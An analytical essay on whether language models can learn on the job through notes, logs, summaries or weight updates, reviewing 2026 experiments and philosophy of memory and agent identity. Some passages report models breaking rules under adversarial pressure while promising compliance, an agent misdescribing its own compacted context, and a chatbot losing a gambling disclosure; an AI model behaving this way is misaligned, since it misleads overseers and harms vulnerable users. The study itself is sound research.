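In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel says that no student would ever learn to play this way, however good the notes became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

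Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve this. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work.

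The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because words are bad at conveying what the fingers and breath should do. Other information, such as a spending limit, can be written down in full. Patel himself expected text summaries to work better in software engineering, where most of the work is already text. Each student in his story also gets only one attempt, whereas a model can practise within a session, and a harness can keep a record of the whole attempt for the next session to read.

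Critics of the essay disagreed about the remedy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment that training by trial and error could resemble the way people learn at work, and that models were worse at it mainly in degree, since they judge their own performance less reliably and learn less from each attempt. A reply in the newsletter Interconnects instead called continual learning, as Patel presents it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", which better management of context could solve. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also expects ordinary progress with notes and long contexts to make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. As an example of a remaining problem, it says the model Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up notes even when they are irrelevant.

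In December 2025, again for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted gradual progress, with human-level continual learning perhaps five to ten years away. He takes the opposing case more seriously in his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employers often say that new staff need six months to become useful, and he asks what would happen if those six months fit into a context window.

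Patel still concludes that learning has to go back into the weights, partly because context takes up so much working memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token in the context takes up 320 kilobytes, while training stored only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token of training text, about 35 million times less. He thinks this compression is also what helps people generalise. The memory argument is stronger against ever-longer context windows than against a file, which takes up working memory only when the model opens it. On files, he repeats the saxophone comparison in a footnote and says he doesn't think you can "accumulate new skills by passing yourself notes".

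He did change his view of the alternative, continuous learning. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to add it to these models. In 2026 he describes a candidate, on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without a session's text as it makes with that text. He suggests that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week and then, if that person approved of the result, absorb what it had learned into its weights.

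### The same experience in text and in weights

Several experiments from 2026 gave a model one body of experience and varied where it went.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, had agents attempt each of 749 software tasks repeatedly, and each attempt after the first could draw on the earlier ones. The record for a task typically ran to more than 80,000 tokens. When the model faced the same tasks again, it solved 76.4 per cent with the record in its context, compared with 5.3 per cent with no experience. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the recorded attempts, reached only 8.0 per cent.

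A third method did much better. With the record in context, the model decided what it would now do at each point in the old attempts, and a copy was trained to make those decisions without the record. This "experience distillation" reached 51.4 per cent, which was about 65 per cent of the gain from having the record in context. On six text-adventure games it kept 93 per cent of the gain. Training on the same experience can therefore be nearly useless or very useful depending on the method, which matters for a theorem that assumes an ideal learner. The test does favour the record, though, because the model was retrying tasks it had already worked on. For the software tasks, Gou and colleagues had kept a successful attempt, so some of the 76.4 per cent may come from reusing a known solution.

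*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by scoring the model on each task before it could learn from it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, worked through 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. Earlier tasks could help with later ones only by revealing how the setting worked. Without experience, the model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. Training by trial and error raised this to 37.0 per cent, records of past attempts to as much as 49.4 per cent, and the best combination of the two to 51.6 per cent.

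In this experiment, written records worked well for carrying facts about the setting but poorly for maintaining the habit of checking before answering. With records in its context, the model spent less time looking up how the apps and the code worked, but on the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without first running a query. In the final task of one sequence, it skipped the query in all 16 attempts, while the model given only training ran one every time. Combining training with the records restored much of the checking and kept the time saved on lookups.

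In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), training the model worked clearly better than giving it examples in context. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to keep to a set of complex rules while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them and changed its tactics as the first one improved. Adding examples from earlier conversations to the context lowered the final success rate from 27.2 to 24.1 per cent, while three ways of updating the weights raised it to between 43.9 and 75.2 per cent. With the best of the three, the model also lost less of what it had learned from earlier conversations, 4.2 percentage points against 8.9 with examples in context. Of these results, this is the closest to the saxophone case, because the model needed to get better at resisting pressure and reading about past attacks didn't help.

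| Experiment | Task | No experience | In context | In weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and colleagues, software | Retry the same tasks | 5.3% | 76.4% | 8.0% (fine-tuning), 51.4% (distillation) | Not reported |
| Gou and colleagues, games (score) | Replay the same games | 18.5 | 45.6 | 17.8 (fine-tuning), 43.8 (distillation) | Not reported |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | New tasks in a familiar setting | 28.8% | 43.5–49.4% | 27.1% (self-distillation), 37.0% (trial and error) | 44.5–51.6% |
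| Fallah and colleagues | Keep to rules under pressure | 27.2% | 24.1% | 43.9–75.2% | Not reported |

The training method matters as much as the choice between text and weights. In tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, self-distillation made the model perform slightly worse than it did with no experience. Fallah and colleagues used the same method to get their 75.2 per cent.

Other results are just as mixed. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2026 experiment by Yao and colleagues found that agents did better when their reflections were trained into the weights than when the same reflections were stored outside, especially on unfamiliar types of question. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lampinen and colleagues in which learning from context generalised more flexibly than fine-tuning. Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, compared the two on a robot-arm task. Training the experience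 into the weights gained one percentage point over a control, which could easily be chance, and the test was too weak to detect the effect it was designed to find. Tu withdrew the claim that experience belongs in the weights but did not call it refuted.

None of these is the matched test on a frontier model that Xu and colleagues say is missing. Most of them also replay records of past attempts, so the stored text is more like an automatic log than a file the model writes for itself. Well-chosen notes might work better than a replay, or they might lose the detail that made the replay useful, as Patel's summaries did.

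### Remembering a limit and remembering how to ride

Part of the dispute is about the word "memory". Thompson agrees with Xu and colleagues that the weights stay fixed, that notes improve what the system does, and that the improvement disappears when the notes are removed. One side calls the notes "not true memory" and the other calls them crude memory. No experiment could show which side is right, because both expect the same results.

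There is also a factual disagreement about how much of what a model could learn from experience will fit into text it can later use. The answer seems to vary with the task. It will also change as training methods improve and as models get better at using their context, which raises the ceiling in the theorem.

Xu and colleagues suggest drawing the line by withholding the record and checking whether the ability remains. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes a system that uses a test of this kind. It trains stored experience into the weights, and deletes the record only after comparing the updated model without the record against the original model with it.

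The distinction between learned weights and written notes is less clear when the learning is stored in an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model. Both Mirtaheri and colleagues and Fallah and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter and left the original weights alone. Xu and colleagues count adapters as part of θ and recommend them for lasting updates because an operator can switch them off. But an adapter is also a stored file that software loads alongside a frozen model. If the operator removes it, the model loses what it learned, just as it would lose the information in its notes if they were removed.

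A note affects the model only if the model opens the file, and even then it is text that the model can quote, discount or misread. An adapter, while loaded, changes the calculation for every input, whether or not anyone expected it to be relevant. This fits the diary comparison well, because a lesson in an adapter is available everywhere, including for the gloves.

Memory trained into weights is available everywhere, but that isn't always an advantage. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that a model with this kind of memory did well on recent material but lost older facts and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. In the paper's proposed design, an answer comes from the weights first and is then checked against a text store. A shopping assistant with only the trained memory might invent a spending limit that the user never set. With a file, the model could see from Monday's empty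 listing that it had no limit on record.

In everyday English, people remember facts, such as that the limit is 400 euros, and also remember how to do things, such as ride a bicycle. A file is a good way for the assistant to remember facts, in some respects better than weights. The saxophone argument, the skipped database checks and the failure of past examples against a persistent attacker are all about remembering how to do things, where the case that notes are only a memo is much stronger.

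## Does a record that the model cannot change count as its memory?

The budget file is a fairly easy case, because the model wrote the note and could later change it. Many systems instead show the model text that it has no way to edit, such as a transcript of old conversations or a summary that other software prepared. Someone who asks whether such a record is the model's memory may be asking any of three things:

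- Does the record carry a trace of the system's own past, so that a reader could learn from it what happened in an earlier session?
- Did the system cause that trace, or did someone outside put it there?
- Can the system revise the record afterwards?

For the budget file, the answer to each question is yes, but in other cases the answer can be yes to some and no to others. Suppose the user phones the shop, and an employee adds "this customer told the assistant 400 euros on Monday" to the assistant's fixed instructions. The instructions now contain information about Monday, but the employee put it there and the assistant can't remove it. Or suppose that on Monday the assistant bought the last cheap helmet and the shop then raised its prices. The assistant helped cause the prices on Tuesday's list, but nobody could learn from the list what happened on Monday.

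### Handbooks, logs and summaries

The answer to all three questions is normally no for fixed instructions, and they fail the dependence test. The assistant may rely on them for every purchase, but a new employee relies on the staff manual in the same way on the first morning, before there is anything to remember.

An automatic log carries a trace of the system's past, and the system causes that trace, because the harness records each message. The model can't edit the log, but it affects the log through what it says and does. If the user raises the limit on Wednesday, the model can reply "Your limit is now 500 euros, replacing the earlier 400", and the harness will store that sentence with the rest. A model that knows about the log could use its replies as a notebook, though the user would have to read the notes. It can also keep something out of the log by not saying it. Since the model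 can add to the log but can't remove anything from it, the log is in practice much like an add-only file.

The model may not lose much if the harness writes the record. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compared three kinds of record on 1,540 questions about past conversations. When the records were searched by meaning, 77.9 per cent of answers were correct with unedited chunks of conversation, 72.2 per cent with facts that a model had extracted, and 70.1 per cent with summaries. Summaries did better only with keyword search, by 62.7 to 59.2 per cent. On average, changing the search method moved accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and changing the kind of record moved it by about six.

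When someone else writes the summary, the trace depends on what that writer chooses to keep. If the user mentions the limit once and then talks about colours for an hour, the summary may be mostly about colours. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) measured the writer's effect by keeping the answering model fixed and changing only the model that summarised the earlier session. On arithmetic problems, the score for recovering the earlier work was 0.38 when a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the summary and 0.88 when the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, because the stronger model kept the individual figures along with the conclusion.

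A better writer didn't always help, though. The same comparison included mem0, a memory product that extracts separate facts instead of summarising. With mem0, the stronger writer lowered the arithmetic score from 0.25 to 0.12 and raised the count of invented numbers in each memory from 25.6 to 32.4. The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison used only 24 cases for each writer. But the answering model was the same throughout, so what it could recover about the past depended heavily on the writer, whose choices it couldn't inspect.

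A model can use a record that a different model wrote. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each built a memory from the same conversations. Those three models and a fourth then answered questions using the memories, and they could use ones built by other models without rebuilding them. So a record's usefulness to a model is not evidence that the model helped make it.

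### The folded page

Martin and colleagues, who argue that a visible trail can stand in for internal memory, have a definition of such records that ignores who wrote them. Their example is a reader called Alice, who folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she next sees the folded corner, she can be sure that she has seen that page before, with its corner unfolded. They call the folded page an *artifact*. In general, an observation o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if an agent that sees o must have seen o′ at some earlier time:

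P(O_t′ = o′ | O_t = o) = 1, for some t′ < t

The guarantee is strict, so if Alice's brother also reads the book and folds its pages, a folded corner no longer proves that she has seen the page and is no longer an artifact for her. Similarly, a log that nobody can edit may be an artifact of Monday's message while a read-write file is not, because the model could have written "4,000 euros" in the file by mistake, or someone could have changed the figure overnight. Under this definition, then, a record is more likely to qualify as an artifact if the model cannot revise it. Martin and colleagues accept that many useful records do not provide certainty, and they leave those for later work.

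Their main theorem states that artifacts reduce how much of the past an agent has to store. Let H be a history of m observations, with the actions in between, that contains both an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees. Remove that earlier observation to get a shorter history, H′. Then

I(O_t+1 ; H) = I(O_t+1 ; H′)

where O_t+1 is the next observation and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The proof takes one step. Whatever the full history reveals about the next observation equals what the short history reveals plus whatever the missing observation would add. The missing observation adds nothing, because the artifact already settles what it was. Alice can therefore forget having seen the page unfolded, and the folded corner will make up for it. A history with several artifacts can lose one observation for each, as long as they guarantee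 different ones.

Taken literally, the definition also covers things that nobody would call a reminder. If every walk begins at the same front door, seeing any other place guarantees that the walker has already seen the door, so every other place in the neighbourhood counts as an artifact of the door.

### A path on a grid

Martin and colleagues tested the idea on learners that had to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Every cell showed its own faint pattern of black and white noise. Each time the learner reached the goal, it earned one point and went back to the start. In the simpler of two designs, it estimated the value of each possible move as a weighted sum of the pixels it saw, using between 16 and 576 weights per move. The number of weights stands for the learner's internal memory.

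The experiments compared grids with some extra visible feature to a bare grid. If a learner with the feature did at least as well as a *larger* learner without it, Martin and colleagues concluded that the smaller one had moved some of its memory into the environment. They repeated each condition with 30 random seeds, meaning 30 different random starting points for the learner's weights. These are the average numbers of times that learners of each size reached the goal:

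| What the grid shows | Trace of the learner's own past? | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | No | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | No | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Landmarks | No | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The learner's own fading trail | Yes | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path drawn on the grid, a learner with 16 weights did more than three times as well as one with 64 weights and no path, and nearly as well as one with 256. The drawn path never changed, so the learner could only read it. Martin and colleagues infer that, at least in learning to navigate, "reading is more fundamental than writing". If that holds more widely, it supports counting an unalterable record as memory.

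The landmarks make this hard to accept. They were squares, circles and other shapes that the experimenters had placed around the grid, and they contained no information about where the learner had been. Yet they passed the same test: at 256 weights, learners with landmarks reached the goal 7,657 times, about as often as learners that could see their own trail. Martin and colleagues fairly use the landmarks to show that the learners weren't merely following paths. But the experimenters also drew the shortest path, so it worked as a map rather than a trace of the learner's past. The measure seems to detect any cue, even a signpost, that makes the task easier for a small learner.

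Another problem with using the number of weights to stand for memory is that learners with more weights also saw more. A learner with 16 weights saw only the four-by-four patch of pixels at the centre of its view, while one with 576 saw the full picture of the cells around it. A line across a tiny patch can be enough to show which way to go, but one tiny patch of noise is hard to tell from another.

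The fading trail is the condition that resembles an automatic log. The learner automatically left a trail wherever it went and could not erase it, although old marks gradually disappeared. Learners with 256 weights and a trail did significantly better than learners with 400 weights and no trail. However, learners without a trail did worse with 400 weights than with 256, so this comparison favored the trail. When both groups had 256 weights, learners with a trail averaged about 760 more visits to the goal, but the standard errors of the two averages were about 280 and 450, so the difference could be due to chance.

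A sharper test would show each learner a fading trail from another learner's run. That trail would look the same but contain no information about the learner's own past, so if the learner did better with its own trail, the difference would be due to memory. An experimenter could run the same test on the shopping assistant by swapping its log for another customer's. The assistant would still have the same information about the shop's website, but the budget would be wrong.

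### Does a memory have to change?

Michaelian (2012) argues in *Is external memory memory?* that faithful records are the wrong sort of thing to be memories. Michaelian points out that human memory fails three of the four conditions that Clark and Chalmers drew from Otto's notebook. People can't retrieve much of what they have stored. They store information because it seems relevant, even if they never believed it, so past endorsement isn't required. And they judge, often without noticing, whether what comes to mind is likely to be true before they accept it, so acceptance isn't automatic.

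Human memories also change, both as the brain stores them and when a person recalls them. In one standard experiment, people who studied a list such as "bed, dream, pyjamas" later remember the word "sleep", which wasn't on it. Michaelian doesn't regard this as a fault. Much of the same brain network is active when people remember the past and when they imagine the future, which suggests that its function is to construct useful pictures of what has happened or might happen. It preserves information only as far as that function requires. A notebook is designed to preserve information unchanged. Michaelian concludes that the two have different functions and that "external memory" is no more memory than fool's gold is gold. The notebook could still be a part of Otto's mind with a different function.

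Heersmink and Carter (2020) draw a similar contrast in *The philosophy of memory technologies*. New experiences blend with and reshape the memories already in a brain, while an entry in a notebook stays separate from the entries around it.

By this standard, an automatic log is about as unlike memory as a record can be. A year from now it will still contain the user's exact sentence about 400 euros, even if the user has since bought a bicycle. But Michaelian's argument doesn't require that the owner of a memory be able to edit it. People don't decide to add "sleep" to the list, and the reworking happens without their control and mostly without their knowledge. ChatGPT's background process, which selects and updates material from old chats, is closer to this than the budget file is, although the model that talks to the user doesn't do the rewriting.

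The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Michaelian compares a notebook with the whole of human memory, including storing and recalling, whereas a log is only a store. When a model reads ten old conversations and works out which bicycle the user would probably like next, it constructs something new from the past without any change to the log. Michaelian limits the conclusion to external memories that existed in 2012, when no notebook came with a reader that could construct something new from its contents, and leaves open whether other kinds could be built.

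### Slime trails

Sims and Kiverstein (2021) defend the opposite view in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, using an organism that has no brain. The yellow slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that leaves slime behind as it creeps over rotting logs in search of food. They argue that this slime is an external memory of where the mould has been. In Martin and colleagues' summary, Sims and Kiverstein require that a memory help the organism survive, that it be able to change, and that some process select what is relevant.

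The main evidence is a 2012 experiment by the biologist Chris Reid and colleagues, which Sims (2024) describes in detail in *Slime Mould and Philosophy*. They put a slime mould in a dish of jelly, with a dry, U-shaped trap between it and a sugar source. In some dishes they coated the jelly with slime beforehand, so that the mould's own trail didn't stand out. The moulds in these dishes spent nearly ten times as long crawling over ground they had already covered as the moulds on clean jelly did. The moulds on clean jelly evidently used their trails to avoid going back.

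It is less clear that the trail satisfies the condition about change. In *Memories without brains*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Sims cites a 2013 follow-up in which a mould crossed slime to reach egg yolk, a rich food it had detected on the other side. Sims takes this to show that the memory is "overwritable", but the mould's response to the slime changed while the slime was still there. A model with a read-only record can also change its response. If the log contains "400 euros at most" and the user writes "I can go up to 500 now", the model can set the old limit aside without changing the log. So if ignoring a record in the light of better information satisfies the condition, a model doesn't need write access. If the record itself has to change, the crossing doesn't show that the trail satisfies the condition. The mould can still add to its trail by crawling, much as the model adds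 to its log by talking.

A closely related mould can also use the trails, which raises the question of whose memory they are. Sims answers that the memory belongs to whichever mould uses the slime, and that slime no mould ever uses isn't a memory trace. Something similar seems to happen inside the cells. When a mould that had learned to tolerate salt fused briefly with one that hadn't, the untrained mould also tolerated salt after they separated. Sims calls this memory without learning and compares it to people following instructions and maps that others wrote, but warns against taking the analogy too far.

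On this view, any record a language model acts on becomes its own memory, whoever produced the record. That is a sensible way to describe a model that takes over another model's notes about a customer, but it is less sensible for the operator's handbook, which would become the assistant's memory of a job it had never done. Many biologists would object that memory has to be internal. Sims quotes a definition of memory by František Baluška and Michael Levin that begins with "experience-dependent modification of internal structure". That definition excludes the slime trail, Otto's notebook and the budget file, whether or not anyone can edit them.

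### Records that nobody chose

If something counted as a memory only when its owner could revise it at will, most human memories wouldn't qualify. People don't choose most of what they remember. They can rehearse a phone number or try not to dwell on an insult, but they can't delete either memory.

External records can be just as involuntary. Heersmink and Carter describe SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck by someone with memory loss, which takes a photo whenever its sensors detect a change in light, angle or position. At the end of the day, someone deletes the irrelevant photos and edits the rest into a record of what the wearer did. Studies have found that looking through such records helps people retain memories of their own lives, and Heersmink has argued that the record can be part of those memories. The wearer causes the photos by moving through the day, but doesn't compose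 them or decide when to take them. In language model terms, SenseCam produces an automatic log, which an editor then turns into a summary.

A deployed language model also can't change its weights, which are a much larger record, any more than it can change a folder that the operator has attached as read-only. Yet Huang and colleagues, like many engineers, call the weights a form of memory, and it is natural to say that a model remembers the capital of France. If a memory must be revisable, then a model without a notes file remembers nothing at all. That requirement is also hard to reconcile with how we describe people, since someone whose brain injury prevents them from forming new memories may still remember their childhood.

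It is harder to say what the weights are a memory *of*. They carry traces of training, which mostly uses text written by people, though training by trial and error also uses the model's own attempts. They carry no trace of what happened on Monday. For the shopping assistant, the weights are therefore closer to the handbook than to the log, because they were finished before it served its first customer and are the same for every customer. The main difference is that the model uses the weights to read the handbook.

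Even Xu and colleagues, who deny that notes are true memory, don't base this on who can edit the record. They object to a file that the model can freely rewrite as much as to a log that it can't change. They would also say that a model had memory if its operator retrained it every night, although the model couldn't change its own weights.

The case for requiring that a model be able to revise its memory is weak, because a record that carries a usable trace of the system's own past already does the main thing people ordinarily expect of a memory. By this standard, an automatic log counts, and a summary counts to the extent that its writer kept what mattered. A fixed handbook doesn't count, however useful it is, because it doesn't record the system's past. Being able to revise the record is still useful, since a model that can't correct a wrong entry has to notice the error, or find the correction,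 every time it reads the record.

### A summary that changes without the model's knowledge

In those cases the text stays the same and the model can't change it. Software can also rewrite the text without the model detecting the change. This is common in long sessions, when the harness shortens a conversation to fit the context window, a process engineers call compaction.

*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes building such a process out of two agents. The second agent tracks how many tokens the first is using. When the count passes a threshold, it pauses the first agent, replaces the contents of its context window with a summary written by a language model, and lets the first agent continue. To test this, Waites set the threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered a compaction. The software recorded 3,404 tokens going into the summariser and 541 coming out.

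Waites then asked the first agent whether it had experienced compaction. It said no, and correctly explained what compaction was. When asked whether its context window contained a summary, it said yes and described the contents accurately. Waites asked how the summary had got there, and the agent said the system had supplied it at the start of the conversation, as a "briefing or recap". It gave the same answer when pressed.

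The explanation was false, but the agent had little evidence to work from. It could see only the text in its window, and a summary of its own conversation can look much like a briefing from an operator. To notice the change, it would have needed to remember the window's earlier contents, which the summary had replaced. Waites compares this to asking someone whether they experienced being asleep, which they can infer from the bed and the clock but didn't experience. Waites then gave the agent similar evidence by adding one line to its input that stated how many compactions had taken place, and the same model with the same prompts answered correctly. This was an informal trial, so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake.

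The summary carries a trace of the system's past. If the second agent counts as part of the system, the system both caused and revised the summary, without the model's involvement. In one respect, this arrangement is the most like human memory as Michaelian describes it, since people don't notice their memories changing either. But people can judge to some extent where a memory came from, for instance by how detailed it is. The agent had no comparable ability until Waites added the counter.

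Knowing that a compaction has happened doesn't bring back what it removed. Waites gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. After several compactions the summary may be all about sport, so the chatbot has no reason to refuse when the person asks for betting tips. Waites suspects that many failures people blame on a model's values are losses of this kind, but the post has no data on how many.

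The proposed safeguard is pinning, which lets the user or the agent mark a document so that each compaction copies it word for word instead of summarising it. The agent still can't write the summary or prevent it, but it can preserve a particular text. If the shopping assistant pinned the 400-euro limit, the limit would still be in its window after any number of summaries. The counter alone would indicate that something might be missing, but not that it was a budget.

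## Do the separate sessions add up to one lasting agent?

An automatic log counts as the shopping assistant's memory because it records the assistant's own past. This assumes the assistant that refused the 450-euro bicycle on Tuesday is the same one that was told the budget on Monday. Both sessions ran on the same model with the same instructions, but so did every other customer's, and only one line in a file linked these two in particular.

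### Perrier and Bennett's objection

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, think people assume this sameness too easily. They propose four conditions that something has to meet before anyone can sensibly call it an agent:

- identifiability: an observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents
- continuity: it remains the same agent from moment to moment within a run
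- persistence: it remains the same agent across separate runs, and small disturbances don't turn it into another
- consistency: descriptions of it don't contradict each other, and its actions fit its aims

These are preconditions, so something could meet all four without being an agent. A person meets them through having one body and a unified mind, a company through stable legal practices, and a traditional program through its fixed code.

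Language models have four traits that make it harder for separate sessions to add up to one lasting agent. Perrier and Bennett call these traits pathologies. The model keeps nothing between calls. Its output is partly random, so the same request can lead to a refusal one time and an order the next. It is sensitive to wording, so it might have accepted the 450-euro bicycle if the note had read "around 400 euros". It also receives everything as text, including the shop's page and the description of what it is supposed to be.

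In their view, a notes file doesn't solve the problem, because "memory is just another form of context". The model stays the same, and its output can still contradict the notes. They therefore call these systems "ontologically stateless" even with memory and tools. A file can also make agents harder to tell apart, since two assistants may run on the same model with partly overlapping files, and one assistant may switch between files.

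Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that these problems aren't unique to language models, because the weights hold information much as a memory does and the answers are usually sensible. They reply that researchers can't yet locate a particular memory in the weights, and that the information there can be unreliable. This reply doesn't apply to the notes file, because anyone can find the budget there and check it.

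They also consider the objection that only performance matters. They accept that the size of the problem is largely an empirical question and that the problem may matter little in low-risk uses, but they expect it to be serious in complex, high-stakes plans. People and companies change too, they say, but a person remains the same person however others describe them. They suspect that no design can remove the problem without making the models less versatile.

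### Missing state or unreliable state?

The remark about context is true of the model, but it doesn't show that the system lacks state. The combination lock's circuit also receives its state as an input, and the lock still has state. The assistant with a file passes the dependence test whether or not we call the file context. Randomness doesn't remove state either. A board game with dice has a state, the position of the pieces, even though the next move depends on a throw.

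Perrier and Bennett's own later mathematics treats these systems as having state. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, describe such a system at a single step as

s = (C, M, π, D)

where C is the text in the context window, M is the contents of the memory store (not the model, as in earlier equations), π is a row of on-off settings, and D is the set of documents that a search has brought in. A transition rule then gives the next s from the present one and the action. This is a state machine, and the notes file is part of its state.

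So the objection is about reliability. In a supplement to the 2026 paper, Perrier and Bennett contrast language-model agents with an older kind of agent program, which keeps its beliefs, goals and intentions in lasting storage and uses them together whenever it acts. The shopping assistant, by contrast, has to fetch its note, and then the model has to give the note enough weight.

There is little evidence on how unreliable this is. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) reports five experiments on agents built from GPT-4o-mini. Each agent was given a name, a role and other attributes, went through a series of simulated conversations, and was scored on the four conditions and on how well it recovered after a disturbance. The scoring for identifiability was strict, and the agents scored 0 in all five experiments because they didn't reliably state their name and role as defined.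 The persistence score measured how similar their descriptions of themselves and their goals stayed between sessions. It was 1 in three experiments and 0 in two.

The zeros for persistence are hard to interpret. The formula divides the change from one session to the next by the largest change between any two sessions. With only two sessions, the score is therefore 1 if the descriptions match exactly and close to 0 if they differ even slightly. The experiment on separate sessions was more useful: the agents scored 1 for persistence both with and without a memory that retrieved earlier material, but they made worse plans with the memory. An agent can evidently describe itself consistently and still make poor use of what it has stored.

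### A note that doesn't reach the decision

The 2026 paper formally describes how an agent can remember its commitments and still not act on them. It treats an agent's identity as a set of commitments and attributes, such as a name, a role or a spending limit. A commitment or attribute is *active* at a given step if it is where it can affect the model's next output. On Monday night the budget was in the file but not active. It became active at the third call of Tuesday's session, when the budget line entered the context window.

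Suppose the user has told the assistant to spend at most 400 euros and to buy only from shops with free returns. The harness fetches only the note that best matches the latest message and drops the previous one. The user asks about the spending limit, then about the returns rule, and the assistant answers both questions correctly. Then the user asks it to order a 450-euro bicycle if the shop's returns policy is acceptable. The harness fetches only the note about returns, so the assistant places the order even though the bicycle costs more than the limit.

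Perrier and Bennett distinguish two conditions that an agent's commitments can meet over a series of steps:

- *occurrence*: for every commitment, there is some step at which it is active
- *co-instantiation*: there is some step at which every commitment is active

The assistant in this example meets only the condition of occurrence. Over many such series, an agent's weak persistence is the share that meet occurrence, and its strong persistence is the share that meet co-instantiation, so strong persistence cannot exceed weak persistence. If one rule is active at every even step and the other at every odd step, weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0. The agent can answer questions about either rule but fails at any decision that requires both.

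Even the strong score is too easy to satisfy here. It counts both rules as present if they were active together at any step in the series, but that step could come long before the order, and a summary might have dropped one of the rules since. Both rules need to be active when the model decides to buy, and even then, a rule in the context window may not influence the model. Perrier and Bennett don't measure either score and leave that to future work.

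If these scores defined what counts as the same agent, Tuesday's assistant would have become Monday's agent only on its third call, which would be odd. The scores are better for measuring whether an agent keeps its commitments in view than for deciding which agent it is.

### The same model with another file

Suppose that on Tuesday the harness loads another customer's file by mistake. The file contains the note "700 euros at most", so the model orders the 450-euro bicycle. If the agent is the model, it made a reasonable decision from the wrong notes, but if the agent is the file, the other customer's assistant placed this user's order.

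Tim Kellogg's *Stateful Agents* (2026) places an agent's identity mainly in its file. Kellogg, who builds such an agent, argues that it is defined by the information it has encountered and by what it keeps and forgets. What it has already stored affects how it interprets new information, and therefore what it stores next. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Kellogg saw agents with the same weights develop in different directions. But Kellogg also describes the weights as a kind of gravity that draws agents back towards the model's usual output unless their users or some other source of new information pulls harder. On this account, the model matters more than the post's subtitle, "It's About The State, Not The LLM", suggests.

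Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They simulated a social network of fifty agents running on a single model, each with a fixed persona (a written character description) and a memory that it wrote itself. At saved points, they swapped either the personas or the memories between agents and measured how far the recipient's behaviour moved towards the donor's. Across twenty pairs, both kinds of swap moved the recipient's behaviour about 60 per cent of the way, and memory swaps had a slightly larger effect.

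The two 60 per cent effects add up to more than the whole difference, probably because the persona and the memory overlap. Each agent wrote its memory while following its persona, so the memory would partly reflect the persona. A file can therefore carry much, but not all, of what distinguishes one agent from another on the same model. Since every agent used the same model, the swaps don't measure how much the model contributes.

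### The same file with another model

Suppose instead that the operator replaces the model on Monday night and keeps the file. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change with three models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave each model the same persona, an assistant that follows company rules, and the same three invented memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. The models then made workplace decisions in which someone might push them to break a rule. There were 5,760 runs across four versions of the setup.

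| Model | Followed the rules, with persona and memories | Effect of persona and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Only Gemma's improvement was larger than chance would easily explain. Gemma differed significantly from each of the other two models, while DeepSeek and GLM were within the variation that Kang and colleagues found when they ran the same model again. The differences are small, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek barely reached significance. But the shared text didn't make the models more alike. Their scores ranged from about 91 to 94 per cent without it and from about 94 to 97 per cent with it.

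Before each decision, the researchers also asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model promised strong or absolute compliance in every run, even in the runs where it later broke the rule. So an operator who only asked the new model whether it would keep to the budget would have learned very little. When the researchers added a paragraph to tell the model that its "identity, values, and accumulated experience" were unchanged, it made no significant difference.

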